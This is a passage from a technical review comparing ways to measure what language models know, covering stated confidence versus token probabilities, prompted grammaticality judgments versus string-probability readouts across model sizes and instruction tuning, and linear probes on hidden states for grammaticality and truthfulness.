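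Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to rank their judgments in the same order as their answer probabilities. This raised the correlation between the two by 0.32 on average across models and tasks, but it sometimes made a model much less likely to give the right answer. For Gemma on trivia, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, while the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

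A perfect correlation between judgments and probabilities isn't obviously the right goal either. Gemma prefers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, yet gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of", where people would normally write "dog". A model should accept both words when judging truth, even though it should strongly favor "dog" when predicting text. Training the judgments to follow the probabilities could make a model less likely to accept true answers that people seldom give.

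### Which measure works better in newer models

More recent comparisons disagree about whether to read a model's confidence from its probabilities or ask the model to state it, largely because they score different things. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was better calibrated than a stated percentage in all six of their tuned models. In the chat format, the average ECE was 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for the percentage. They had the models judge all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers being judged were wrong. A model that stated 90% for everything would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test. If it judged only its own answers, as in Tian and colleagues' approach, and 80% of them were right, its ECE would be 0.10.

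That habit is common in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's message to the model's own previous reply, P(True) rose by 16 points on average and the stated percentage by 18.

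Token probabilities have a similar weakness, which Kim and Kang (2026) measured directly in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Using five open chat models and four sets of questions, they kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its probability. They averaged over the answer's tokens to keep long answers from scoring lower.

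| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.57 |
| Answer probability after a request for a short guess | 0.72 |
| Answer probability after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a confidence | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |

Asking the model appears to work better than reading its probabilities when the prompt is the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. The average probability of the answers was also 0.15 with the bare question and 0.73 with the original prompt, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether or not it is true. If so, reading the probabilities has an auxiliary demand of its own, since it measures knowledge of the answer only if the model is also likely to reply in that form.

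When Kim and Kang gave models answers to judge, the models' stated confidence did poorly at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On average, models gave the correct answer only 0.06 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 22% of these pairs, they gave the wrong answer more confidence.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a token-based measure. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) averaged over every token of the reply, including a short explanation, so their measure partly reflected how predictable the wording was. They compared 80 models on a harder version of MMLU. Having another model rate how much the reply hedged, with words like "probably", worked better than either this average or the stated number. They also found that tuning made Qwen3 models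 better calibrated by all three methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who used the probabilities of the option letters, found that tuning made two Qwen3 models worse calibrated.

### Models that reason first

Written reasoning tends to make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than other models and made over 20% fewer highly overconfident predictions. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes such gains to the reasoning itself. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of long, exploratory reasoning.

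*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares stated confidence with token probabilities for detecting unsafe or invented content, allowing only 1% false alarms. Stated confidence missed most cases, catching 10% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and token probabilities did better.

The effect of reasoning on token probabilities varies between model families. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of the option letters after the reasoning had ended. gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an answer early in their reasoning and put nearly all the probability on one letter, as many instruction-tuned models do. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options at length. Their probabilities stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as those of base models, or better.

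Müller and colleagues also tested longer answers to questions in science and mathematics, using 685,000 replies from models of up to 70 billion parameters. Stated confidence had no relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models and only a weak one in reasoning models, chiefly gpt-oss. Of the four methods they compared, including P(True), only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. It also requires the most computation, because the model has to answer each question many times. For reasoning models on mathematics, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that combining agreement with stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than either alone.

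Training can narrow these differences. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method for teaching reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately. The method also cut the calibration error of an agreement-based measure from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in training. For the latest closed models, outsiders can often measure only stated confidence and agreement. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

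### When the popular answer is false

Agreement works well when a model's errors are scattered. If the model does not know a date, ten samples may give seven different years, and the low agreement is a useful warning. But a popular misconception produces the same wrong answer every time, so agreement is high. This probably contributes to the large calibration errors Tian and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's ECE for agreement was 0.445, compared with 0.078 on ordinary trivia.

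Models were still poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA when asked to judge their answers. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350. For ChatGPT, an estimate of P(True) had an ECE of 0.470, slightly worse than the 0.451 for agreement. A model learns how to judge answers from the same text that contains the misconceptions, so its judgments can repeat them.

Kadavath and colleagues got a better result on TruthfulQA than Tian and colleagues did. They showed their models the possible answers, and their largest base models were well calibrated when choosing a letter. The two groups tested different models, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows that a model can be well calibrated on questions designed to attract a popular falsehood when it can compare the falsehood with the true answer. A later section on probes covers whether a model represents the truth internally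 even when it writes and endorses the falsehood.

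## How model size and instruction tuning change the gap

Auxiliary task demands should hurt weak models more than strong ones, because a weak model is more likely to have trouble with the question itself. Psychologists see this pattern in children. Infants of six to nine months can't yet say any words, but they look toward an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the same pattern holds for language models.

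### Task demands in small and large models

Hu and Frank measured four abilities, each with two tests that differ in their demands:

| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers | Have the model write the answer |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Have the model write the answer |
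| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability after the passage | Read its probability after a prompt that asks for the most likely next word |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Compare the string probabilities of a minimal pair | Ask which of the two sentences is more grammatically correct |

In one question from the second row, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. A model may give $1.50 a higher probability than $3 and still write neither, because a third answer is more probable than both.

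Reducing a test's demands is different from making its problems easier. Larger numbers make sums harder, while putting the sums into a story adds demands that have nothing to do with arithmetic.

The 13 models came from five open families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. All were base models. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the tests in log odds. With a for the accuracy on the less demanding test and b for the accuracy on the more demanding one,

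gap = log [ a / (1 − a) ] − log [ b / (1 − b) ]

Accuracies of 90% and 70% give a gap of 2.2 − 0.85, or 1.35. Accuracies of 70% and 50% are also 20 points apart, but their gap is only 0.85, because log odds give more weight to differences near 100%. For last words, the gap is a difference in log probability.

The gap generally shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically reliable for digit patterns, last words and grammar, though the evidence was weakest for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not reliable for the questions with tempting wrong answers, which larger models favored more strongly. The Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance on the grammar prompt at every size, and Hu and Frank tested only one Mistral model, so the evidence within families comes from two Gemma and three Llama-2 models.

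They also tested ten versions of OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its training, on digit patterns and on predicting the last word of a passage. The abilities appeared earlier in training on the less demanding tests. The probability of the right last word soon leveled off when the model saw only the passage, but kept rising for longer when it saw the prompt. A researcher who used only the prompt would have concluded that the model learned to predict these words much later than it did.

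Part of the grammar gap may come from order bias. Hu and Frank showed each pair of sentences in both orders and scored each answer separately, so a model that always answered "1" got 50%. Song and colleagues later averaged the log probabilities over the two orders, which can reveal a preference for the grammatical sentence that order bias hides.

Auxiliary demands explain why prompted judgments catch up with probability readouts as models improve, but not why they would become more accurate than the readouts. Removing every such demand would only make a judgment as good as the knowledge behind it. If prompted judgments are more accurate, either the readouts have demands of their own or the judgments draw on something else.

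### Prompts overtake readouts

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs (670 from BLiMP and 378 from a linguistics journal). Models under 70 billion parameters did better when scored by string probability, while models of 70 billion or more did better when prompted. Song and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models understand the prompts better.

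Five of the eight large models were instruction-tuned, compared with four of the 13 smaller ones, so tuning rather than size could account for some of the effect.

Even when both methods were highly accurate, they often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means that two sets of answers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 means that they always agree. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs with unrelated errors and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25. At that kappa, each method would be right on about two thirds of the pairs that the other got wrong.

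### Separating size from tuning

White and Arase tested base and tuned versions of the same large models on FreqBLiMP, their version of BLiMP with common and rare words. They scored each pair by the total log probability of the bare sentences, by the same total with the grammatical framing described earlier, and by yes/no questions, comparing the probability of "yes" for the two sentences. These are the average accuracies:

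| Model | Bare sentence | With grammatical framing | Yes/no judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 74.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 77.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
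| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

The reversal does not depend on instruction tuning. Yes/no judgments beat the bare-sentence readout in five of the seven base models, including two with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each family with two sizes, the larger base model gave better yes/no judgments, while the readout hardly changed. The model size at which prompts start to beat the readout is also not fixed, since these small models are well below the 70 billion parameters reported by Song and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts and items, and either difference could change the size at which the reversal occurs.

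Instruction tuning widened the gap, most of all in Gemma-4-31B. Its readout accuracy fell from 77.4% to 58.9%, not far above guessing, while its yes/no accuracy rose from 81.1% to 88.3%. White and Arase write that tuning "consistently reduces" accuracy by string probability, but in their own results Llama-3.1-70B rose from 75.3% to 76.4%. The readout accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell by only 1.4 points. A large fall in one model and small changes in two others are weak evidence for a general effect.

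The methods also have different strengths. These are the averages for six base models on pairs with common words:

| Contrast | Bare sentence | Yes/no judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "This ex-husband feels the daughter would conduct herself" against the same sentence with the two people swapped | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" against "Andrea isn't responded by Irene" | 79.9% | 91.4% |
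| A gap in subject position | 94.2% | 80.2% |
| A gap in subject position, over a longer distance | 95.7% | 75.5% |

The sentences in the first two rows differ in more than grammar. Swapping the people changes who does the feeling, and "avoided" and "responded" are not equally common, so differences in meaning and word frequency also affect the comparison of probabilities, unlike in an ideal minimal pair. A model can ignore such differences when it answers a question about grammar, which would explain part of the prompts' lead without any extra grammatical knowledge. It does not explain why the prompts did worse on gaps.

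### What tuning does to the answer

Tuning may matter most for the reply that users see. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models of up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, using both a readout and a forced choice with each pair shown in both orders. In the forced choice, ten models almost always chose the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for. Base models chose the same sentence in both orders on at most about 19% of the pairs. Four models did so on more than 60%; all four were tuned, and the smallest had 4 billion parameters.

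Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that for the other models a prompted score mostly reflects answer position. That is true of the written answers, but the paper's accuracy figures average the log probabilities over both orders, which cancels a constant bias. A model that ignored the sentences would score about 50%, whereas the base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 84.6%, above its readout of 80.1%. Its answer probabilities must have carried information about grammar that its preference for one letter usually hid in the written answers.

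Tuning also lowered the readout in five of the six pairs of base and tuned models. It fell from 68.4% to 57.8% in Llama-3.2-1B, for example. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, where it rose from 62.8% to 64.0%.

Four models answered consistently, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Prompting and the readout did not differ reliably in three of them, and the readout was better in the fourth.

### The comparison in 101 languages

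Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared base and tuned models from six families on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs test agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. For the forced choice, they asked in English which of two sentences was correct. These are the results for the largest model of each family, with every language counting equally:

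| Model | Readout, base | Readout, tuned | Forced choice, base | Forced choice, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.2% | 79.5% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 85.6% | 76.1% | 84.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.9% | 79.2% | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 80.4% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | 83.5% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya, 3.35 billion | 76.7% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

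Only the tuned Gemma 4 did better when prompted than on the readout. Tuning slightly lowered its forced-choice accuracy, so the reversal came entirely from a 9.5-point drop in readout accuracy. On FreqBLiMP, tuning had both improved the same model's judgments and lowered its readout accuracy.

The scoring method may have lowered the accuracy measured with prompts. Chen and Jumelet showed each pair in only one order and chose the good sentence's position by its length. This spreads the good sentences over both positions, so a model that always replies "1" gets about half of them right, but a model's preference for one position can still affect individual answers.

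The readouts are not entirely comparable either, because Chen and Jumelet gave the base models bare text but put the sentences inside the chat format for the tuned models. The loss may therefore come from the format as well as the tuning. Adding "The following is a sentence in German", or the equivalent for each language, raised the tuned Gemma 4's readout from 76.1% to 79.8%, so some of its apparent loss depends on what comes before the sentence.

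On 14.5% of all pairs, the base Gemma 4 model was right and the tuned model was wrong, while the reverse was true on only 2.9%. One pair the tuned model got wrong was "Many details remain to be worked out" against the same sentence with "remains". Tuning mostly overturned weaker preferences. The base model had favored the good sentence by a median of 5.0 in log probability on the pairs that the tuned model lost, and by 8.0 on those it kept. Pairs from languages with little text on the web were more likely to flip even when the base model's margin was the same.

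In the Gemma 3 family, which Chen and Jumelet tested at four sizes, the gap narrowed with size in the seven languages with the most web text. The tuned models' readout scored 22.8 points higher than the prompt at 1 billion parameters and 3.8 points higher at 27 billion. In the languages with the least web text, the gap was small at both sizes, 3.5 and 4.7 points, because even the readout was not far above chance. A small gap can therefore mean either that prompting captures most of what the model knows or that the model knows little.

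These results don't show whether models judge grammar better when they can reason first. Chen and Jumelet switched off the reasoning mode of the models that had one, and Babarytskyi and colleagues did not test reasoning either. Written reasoning could improve prompted judgments, but if a model got the answer by reciting a grammar rule, we would learn little about the knowledge behind its string probabilities.

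### Sentences a model would not write

The widest reversals outside FreqBLiMP come from *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, in which Robert Pasternak tested whether models know where stress belongs in a sentence. He wrote 282 pairs by hand, each with a context that makes one sentence better. Some examples are:

| Context | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks who received a book from Phil. | Phil gave a book to the SENATOR. | Phil gave a BOOK to the senator. |
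| Sarah was considering a green shirt but bought a red one. | Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt. | Sarah didn't buy the green SHIRT. |
| Sandy did not unlock the door. | The door is still LOCKED. | The DOOR is still locked. |

He marked the stress in eight usual ways: capitals, underlining in HTML (the code behind web pages), and bold, italic and emphasized text in both HTML and Markdown, a simpler formatting code. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He tested each with a readout, two forced-choice prompts and two yes/no prompts, and calculated the prompted scores so that order bias and yes bias canceled out, as described earlier.

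The readout was more accurate than chance in every model and more accurate than the prompts in the smaller ones. Prompted accuracy generally rose with size, and forced choice usually did better than yes/no questions. In five combinations of model and prompt, forced choice was significantly more accurate than the readout, by a wide margin in the larger Gemma 4 models. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 95.3% with one prompt and 91.7% with the other, and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion reached 91.3%. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some pairs could be answered without them. This effect was far too small to explain the results.

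He proposes that prompts work better on text a model would not write, because the model only has to read the sentence, not produce it. For example, a chat model rarely puts bold tags around a word unless someone has used them first. A forced choice also shows the two sentences side by side, which makes it clear that the question is about where the stress goes.

To test this, he replaced the usual markers with ten random ones, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Models should be even less likely to write these, so the readout should lose more accuracy than the forced choice. It generally did, even after a statistical correction for its often higher starting accuracy, though it still beat chance in all 17 models. Forced choice now significantly beat the readout in 12 combinations, up from five.

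The result supports the prediction but leaves the cause uncertain. Both sentences in a pair contain the same marker, so a general tendency to avoid writing it should largely cancel out. That tendency would have to act indirectly, for example by making the probabilities around the marker erratic enough to hide a small preference for one position. The yes/no prompts also put the marked sentence in the input, but their results fell to about chance with the random markers, so reading the sentence instead of producing it was not enough. The side-by-side comparison may be the main cause, although Pasternak notes that better wording might improve the yes/no results.

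A researcher could test these explanations by showing the model a few correctly marked sentences before taking the readout. If the problem arose because the markers were strange to the model, the readout should improve. Pasternak suggests also testing other text that models rarely write, such as nonstandard dialects, well-formed nonsense and obvious falsehoods.

Log probabilities can also match people's judgments less well than prompted answers do because the test items are not matched. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares both methods with people's ratings of general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompted answers agreed with people better than log probabilities did. The statements share no wording, so their probabilities also depend on word frequency, word length and how often people make each claim.

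### The same knowledge or a separate skill

The reversal may have happened because capable models understand the question, so prompts now measure the same knowledge as the readout. Alternatively, tuning may have taught models a separate skill of judging sentences while distorting the probabilities they assign to strings.

The evidence for distortion is strong in Gemma 4. In two independent studies that used different sentences, its readout fell sharply while its prompted accuracy stayed above 80%. The readout partly recovered when a few words introduced the sentence, which suggests that at least some of the knowledge remained. White and Arase think that a tuned model's probability for a bare sentence may reflect the habits of dialogue more than grammar. But the effect was small in several other large models, so distortion cannot explain the reversal in general.

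There is less evidence that tuning creates the ability to judge sentences. In White and Arase's study, the judgments of five base models were already more accurate than their readouts, and tuning added only 1.3 to 7.2 points to the yes/no accuracy of the three largest. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.7%, 3 points below its base version. Most of the ability seems to come from pretraining text, which often discusses correct and incorrect sentences. Tuning then helps a model turn that ability into a usable reply.

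This leaves open whether the judgments and the string probabilities draw on the same knowledge. Even if they do, prompts can score higher because the readout also depends on meaning, word frequency and style. Adding the grammatical framing, which should reduce these influences, raised the base models' average readout score from 76.8% to 79.7%, closing part of the gap to the best prompted scores. The low item-by-item agreement in Song and colleagues' study is harder to explain if the knowledge is shared, but noise in the readout would also lower agreement.

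A model's stated judgments can be much more accurate than its probabilities, as a Ukrainian test shows. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name when addressing someone, so "Oleh, come in" should begin with "Olezhe". The tuned version of Lapa, a model adapted to Ukrainian, gave the standard sentence a higher string probability than the nonstandard one in only 58% of such pairs. Its prompted accuracy on the whole test was 98.6%, so it must have been right on at least 93% of these pairs when prompted. The prompt asked which sentence followed the standard, so the model could use explanations of the rule from its training text, while its probabilities also reflected how people write.

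Even here, the probabilities reflected the rule. The standard forms often take more tokens, which lowers their total. When Babarytskyi and colleagues divided the total by the number of tokens, the base version's accuracy on these pairs rose from 56% to 95%. Low accuracy can therefore result from how researchers measure probabilities, just as it can from how they measure stated judgments.

Pasternak offers a third reading, in which prompts test something like comprehension and string probabilities measure something like production. A model has to both interpret its input and continue it, and it may use different knowledge for each. On this view, a judgment that does not draw on the model's string probabilities could still be good evidence of what the model knows about language.

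Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these readings. A more direct test would compare a tuned model's judgments on each pair with the readouts of its own base version and of an unrelated, equally accurate base model. If tuning gives a model better access to what it learned in pretraining, its judgments should match its own base version's readouts more closely than the other model's, including on the pairs where its base version is wrong.

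## Reading grammaticality and truth from a model's hidden states

String probabilities and replies both come from the end of a model's computation. Before that, the network produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state* for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Anyone with a model's weights can record these numbers and search them for information that does not appear in its outputs.

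A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train for this search. To build one for grammaticality, they run a model on many sentences labeled good or bad and save a hidden state for each. They usually take it at the final period, because by then the network has processed the whole sentence. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

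P(good | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until the good sentences get high values and the bad ones low values. The language model does not change. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences, and if it beats a suitable baseline, they conclude that the hidden states contain information about grammaticality.

### Reading a property or learning it

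That conclusion can be wrong, because the probe also learns from the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if hidden states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Its accuracy would then reflect its own learning and reveal little about what the model had computed.

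Their remedy is a *control task* with made-up labels. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cabinet" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo cannot have represented these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

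| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network improves very little on the real tags but memorizes far more of the random ones, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so pure memorization is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which penalizes a probe that needs a lot of data or complexity to do well. Selectivity is still in use, and the survey *Understanding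 AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to interpret a probe's accuracy.

A control is most useful when it tests for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

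### A probe trained on scrambled sentences

Researchers can also train a grammaticality probe on one kind of error and test it on others. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books and damaged each one by inserting one to five random words ("They had to Krenz do it"), deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighboring tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences unacceptable.

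They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged versions, using six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the layer by its results on held-out scrambled sentences, and middle layers generally did best. Then they tested the probes on BLiMP, on SyntaxGym and on CoLA, a collection of single sentences with acceptability labels. The probes had seen no labeled examples from these benchmarks.

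They used two scores. Accuracy on minimal pairs compares each good sentence only with its own partner. AUC, the measure used earlier for unpaired sentences, compares it with every bad sentence in the test. For string probability, Wang and colleagues used the average log probability per token, which worked better than the total. These are the approximate ranges over the six models:

| Test | String probability | Probe |
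|---|---|---|
| BLiMP pairs, accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP sentences, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.72–0.79 |
| CoLA sentences, AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym sentences, AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probe's advantage on pairs ranged from almost nothing in OLMo-3-7B to 13 points in Gemma-2-9B, and it varied with the type of grammatical contrast. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on words like "ever" was 91% with the probe and 71% with string probability, but on ellipsis the probe was 8 points worse. The gain on single sentences was more consistent. Leivada and colleagues object that no cut-off on string probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A cut-off on the probe's score does better but would still make many mistakes, because an AUC of 0.79 means that an ungrammatical sentence outscores a grammatical one about a fifth of the time.

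The probe was probably detecting something the models already represented, since it seems unlikely to have learned about "ever" from random insertions and shuffles. The English probes also worked in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUC for Swedish sentences was 0.83 with the probe and 0.66 with string probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, string probability was more accurate in all four models tested.

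Wang and colleagues also compared the probes with prompted yes/no judgments, giving the models a few worked examples. The probes were more accurate for every model on every benchmark. If that is right, string probabilities and prompted judgments both understate what these models encode about grammar, and a model that does badly by both methods may still represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

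The comparison favors the probe, though, because it learned from tens of thousands of labeled sentences, while the prompt contained only a few. The models also weren't instruction-tuned. When prompted, the large instruction-tuned models that White and Arase tested judged 85% to 88% of FreqBLiMP pairs correctly, about as well as the best of these probes did on BLiMP. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a probe would beat prompting in models like those.

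### Is the probe tracking something else?

Models usually give the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability, so a grammaticality probe might be detecting probability in the hidden states. Wang and colleagues could predict a sentence's average log probability moderately well from its last hidden state. But the rank correlation between that probability and the grammaticality probe's score was only 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, and adding the probability to the probe's inputs did not consistently improve its results.

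Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this more directly. They used an even simpler probe, which needs only the average hidden state of the good sentences, μ₁, and that of the bad ones, μ₀. After centering the data, it calls a sentence with hidden state x grammatical if

(μ₁ − μ₀) · x > 0

The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe classifies a sentence by where it lies along that direction. Li and Kim applied the probe to the last layer of 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. As a control, they fitted the same probe to shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful if it was reliably better than this control and at least 5 points more accurate. They based the 5-point margin on a test at the word just before a sentence goes wrong, such as "dogs"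 in "These dogs likes to jump". There is no error to detect yet at such words, and the probes detected nothing beyond noise.

Li and Kim fitted a probe to examples from linguistics articles and a textbook. It succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 paradigms in the smallest model and on 94% in the largest Qwen3 model. On minimal pairs, its average accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below string probability to 6.9 points above, and larger models generally did better. The probe's advantage in Wang and colleagues' study therefore does not always hold. Li and Kim did not search for the best layer, which probably lowered their probe's accuracy somewhat.

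To separate grammaticality from probability, they reversed the usual relation in the training data, drawing the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical and fail on new ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in some it rose. Successful probes had originally averaged only 66.6% on English sentences in five of the strongest models, but a probe that relied on probability should have lost all of its advantage over guessing.

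This is stronger evidence against the probe tracking the probability of the whole sentence than against it tracking local surprise. An ungrammatical sentence about a common topic can be quite probable overall and still contain one very unexpected word, and a probe might react to that word. But implausible sentences contain unexpected words too, so a probe that reacts to them should also pick out implausible events.

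Probes for grammaticality mostly did not detect plausibility. Wang and colleagues' probes did much worse than string probability on Kauf and colleagues' pairs of grammatical sentences, one describing a plausible event and the other an implausible one. Li and Kim fitted probes to grammatical contrasts and tested them on plausibility, truth, vividness and similar properties. These probes succeeded in 11% of cases, compared with 56% on other grammatical contrasts. Probes fitted to plausible sentences worked nearly as well on implausible ones, losing an average of 1.1 points.

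The overlap of 11% still left open whether the probes were partly detecting general oddness. Li and Kim therefore took a direction φ that separates sentences by one of the other properties and removed it from the grammatical direction θ:

θ_new = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) × φ

The probes worked about as well afterwards. They stopped working when φ was instead the average direction of other grammar probes, so the procedure can remove a signal that is present. Together, these tests are good evidence that many models represent grammaticality separately from plausibility and overall probability, although it is weaker for the smallest models.

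### Right answers that a model never writes

Earlier research on factual knowledge had a similar result. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For a tuned Mistral-7B model on trivia questions, the AUC was 0.85 for the probe, 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities and 0.74 for P(True), which prompts the model to judge its answer.

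When trained on one type of question, these probes rarely beat token probabilities on another type unless both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several representations of truthfulness instead of a universal one. The probes may also detect only the model's uncertainty, which does not require information about the right answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a test to address that problem. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks the possible answers to one question:

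K = number of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher / number of all such pairs

If a score computed from a model's hidden states gives a higher K than any score computed from its outputs, the model has *hidden knowledge*. The study asked each of three tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For every question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. It trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing the model's right answer with a wrong one. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognize familiar questions instead of right answers.

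One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma-2-9B's scores:

| Answer | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
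| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually write "BMW" and then judge it correct, but the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. However, both right answers score below 0.5, the usual cut-off, so a researcher who used the probe with that cut-off to classify answers as right or wrong would reject every answer in the table.

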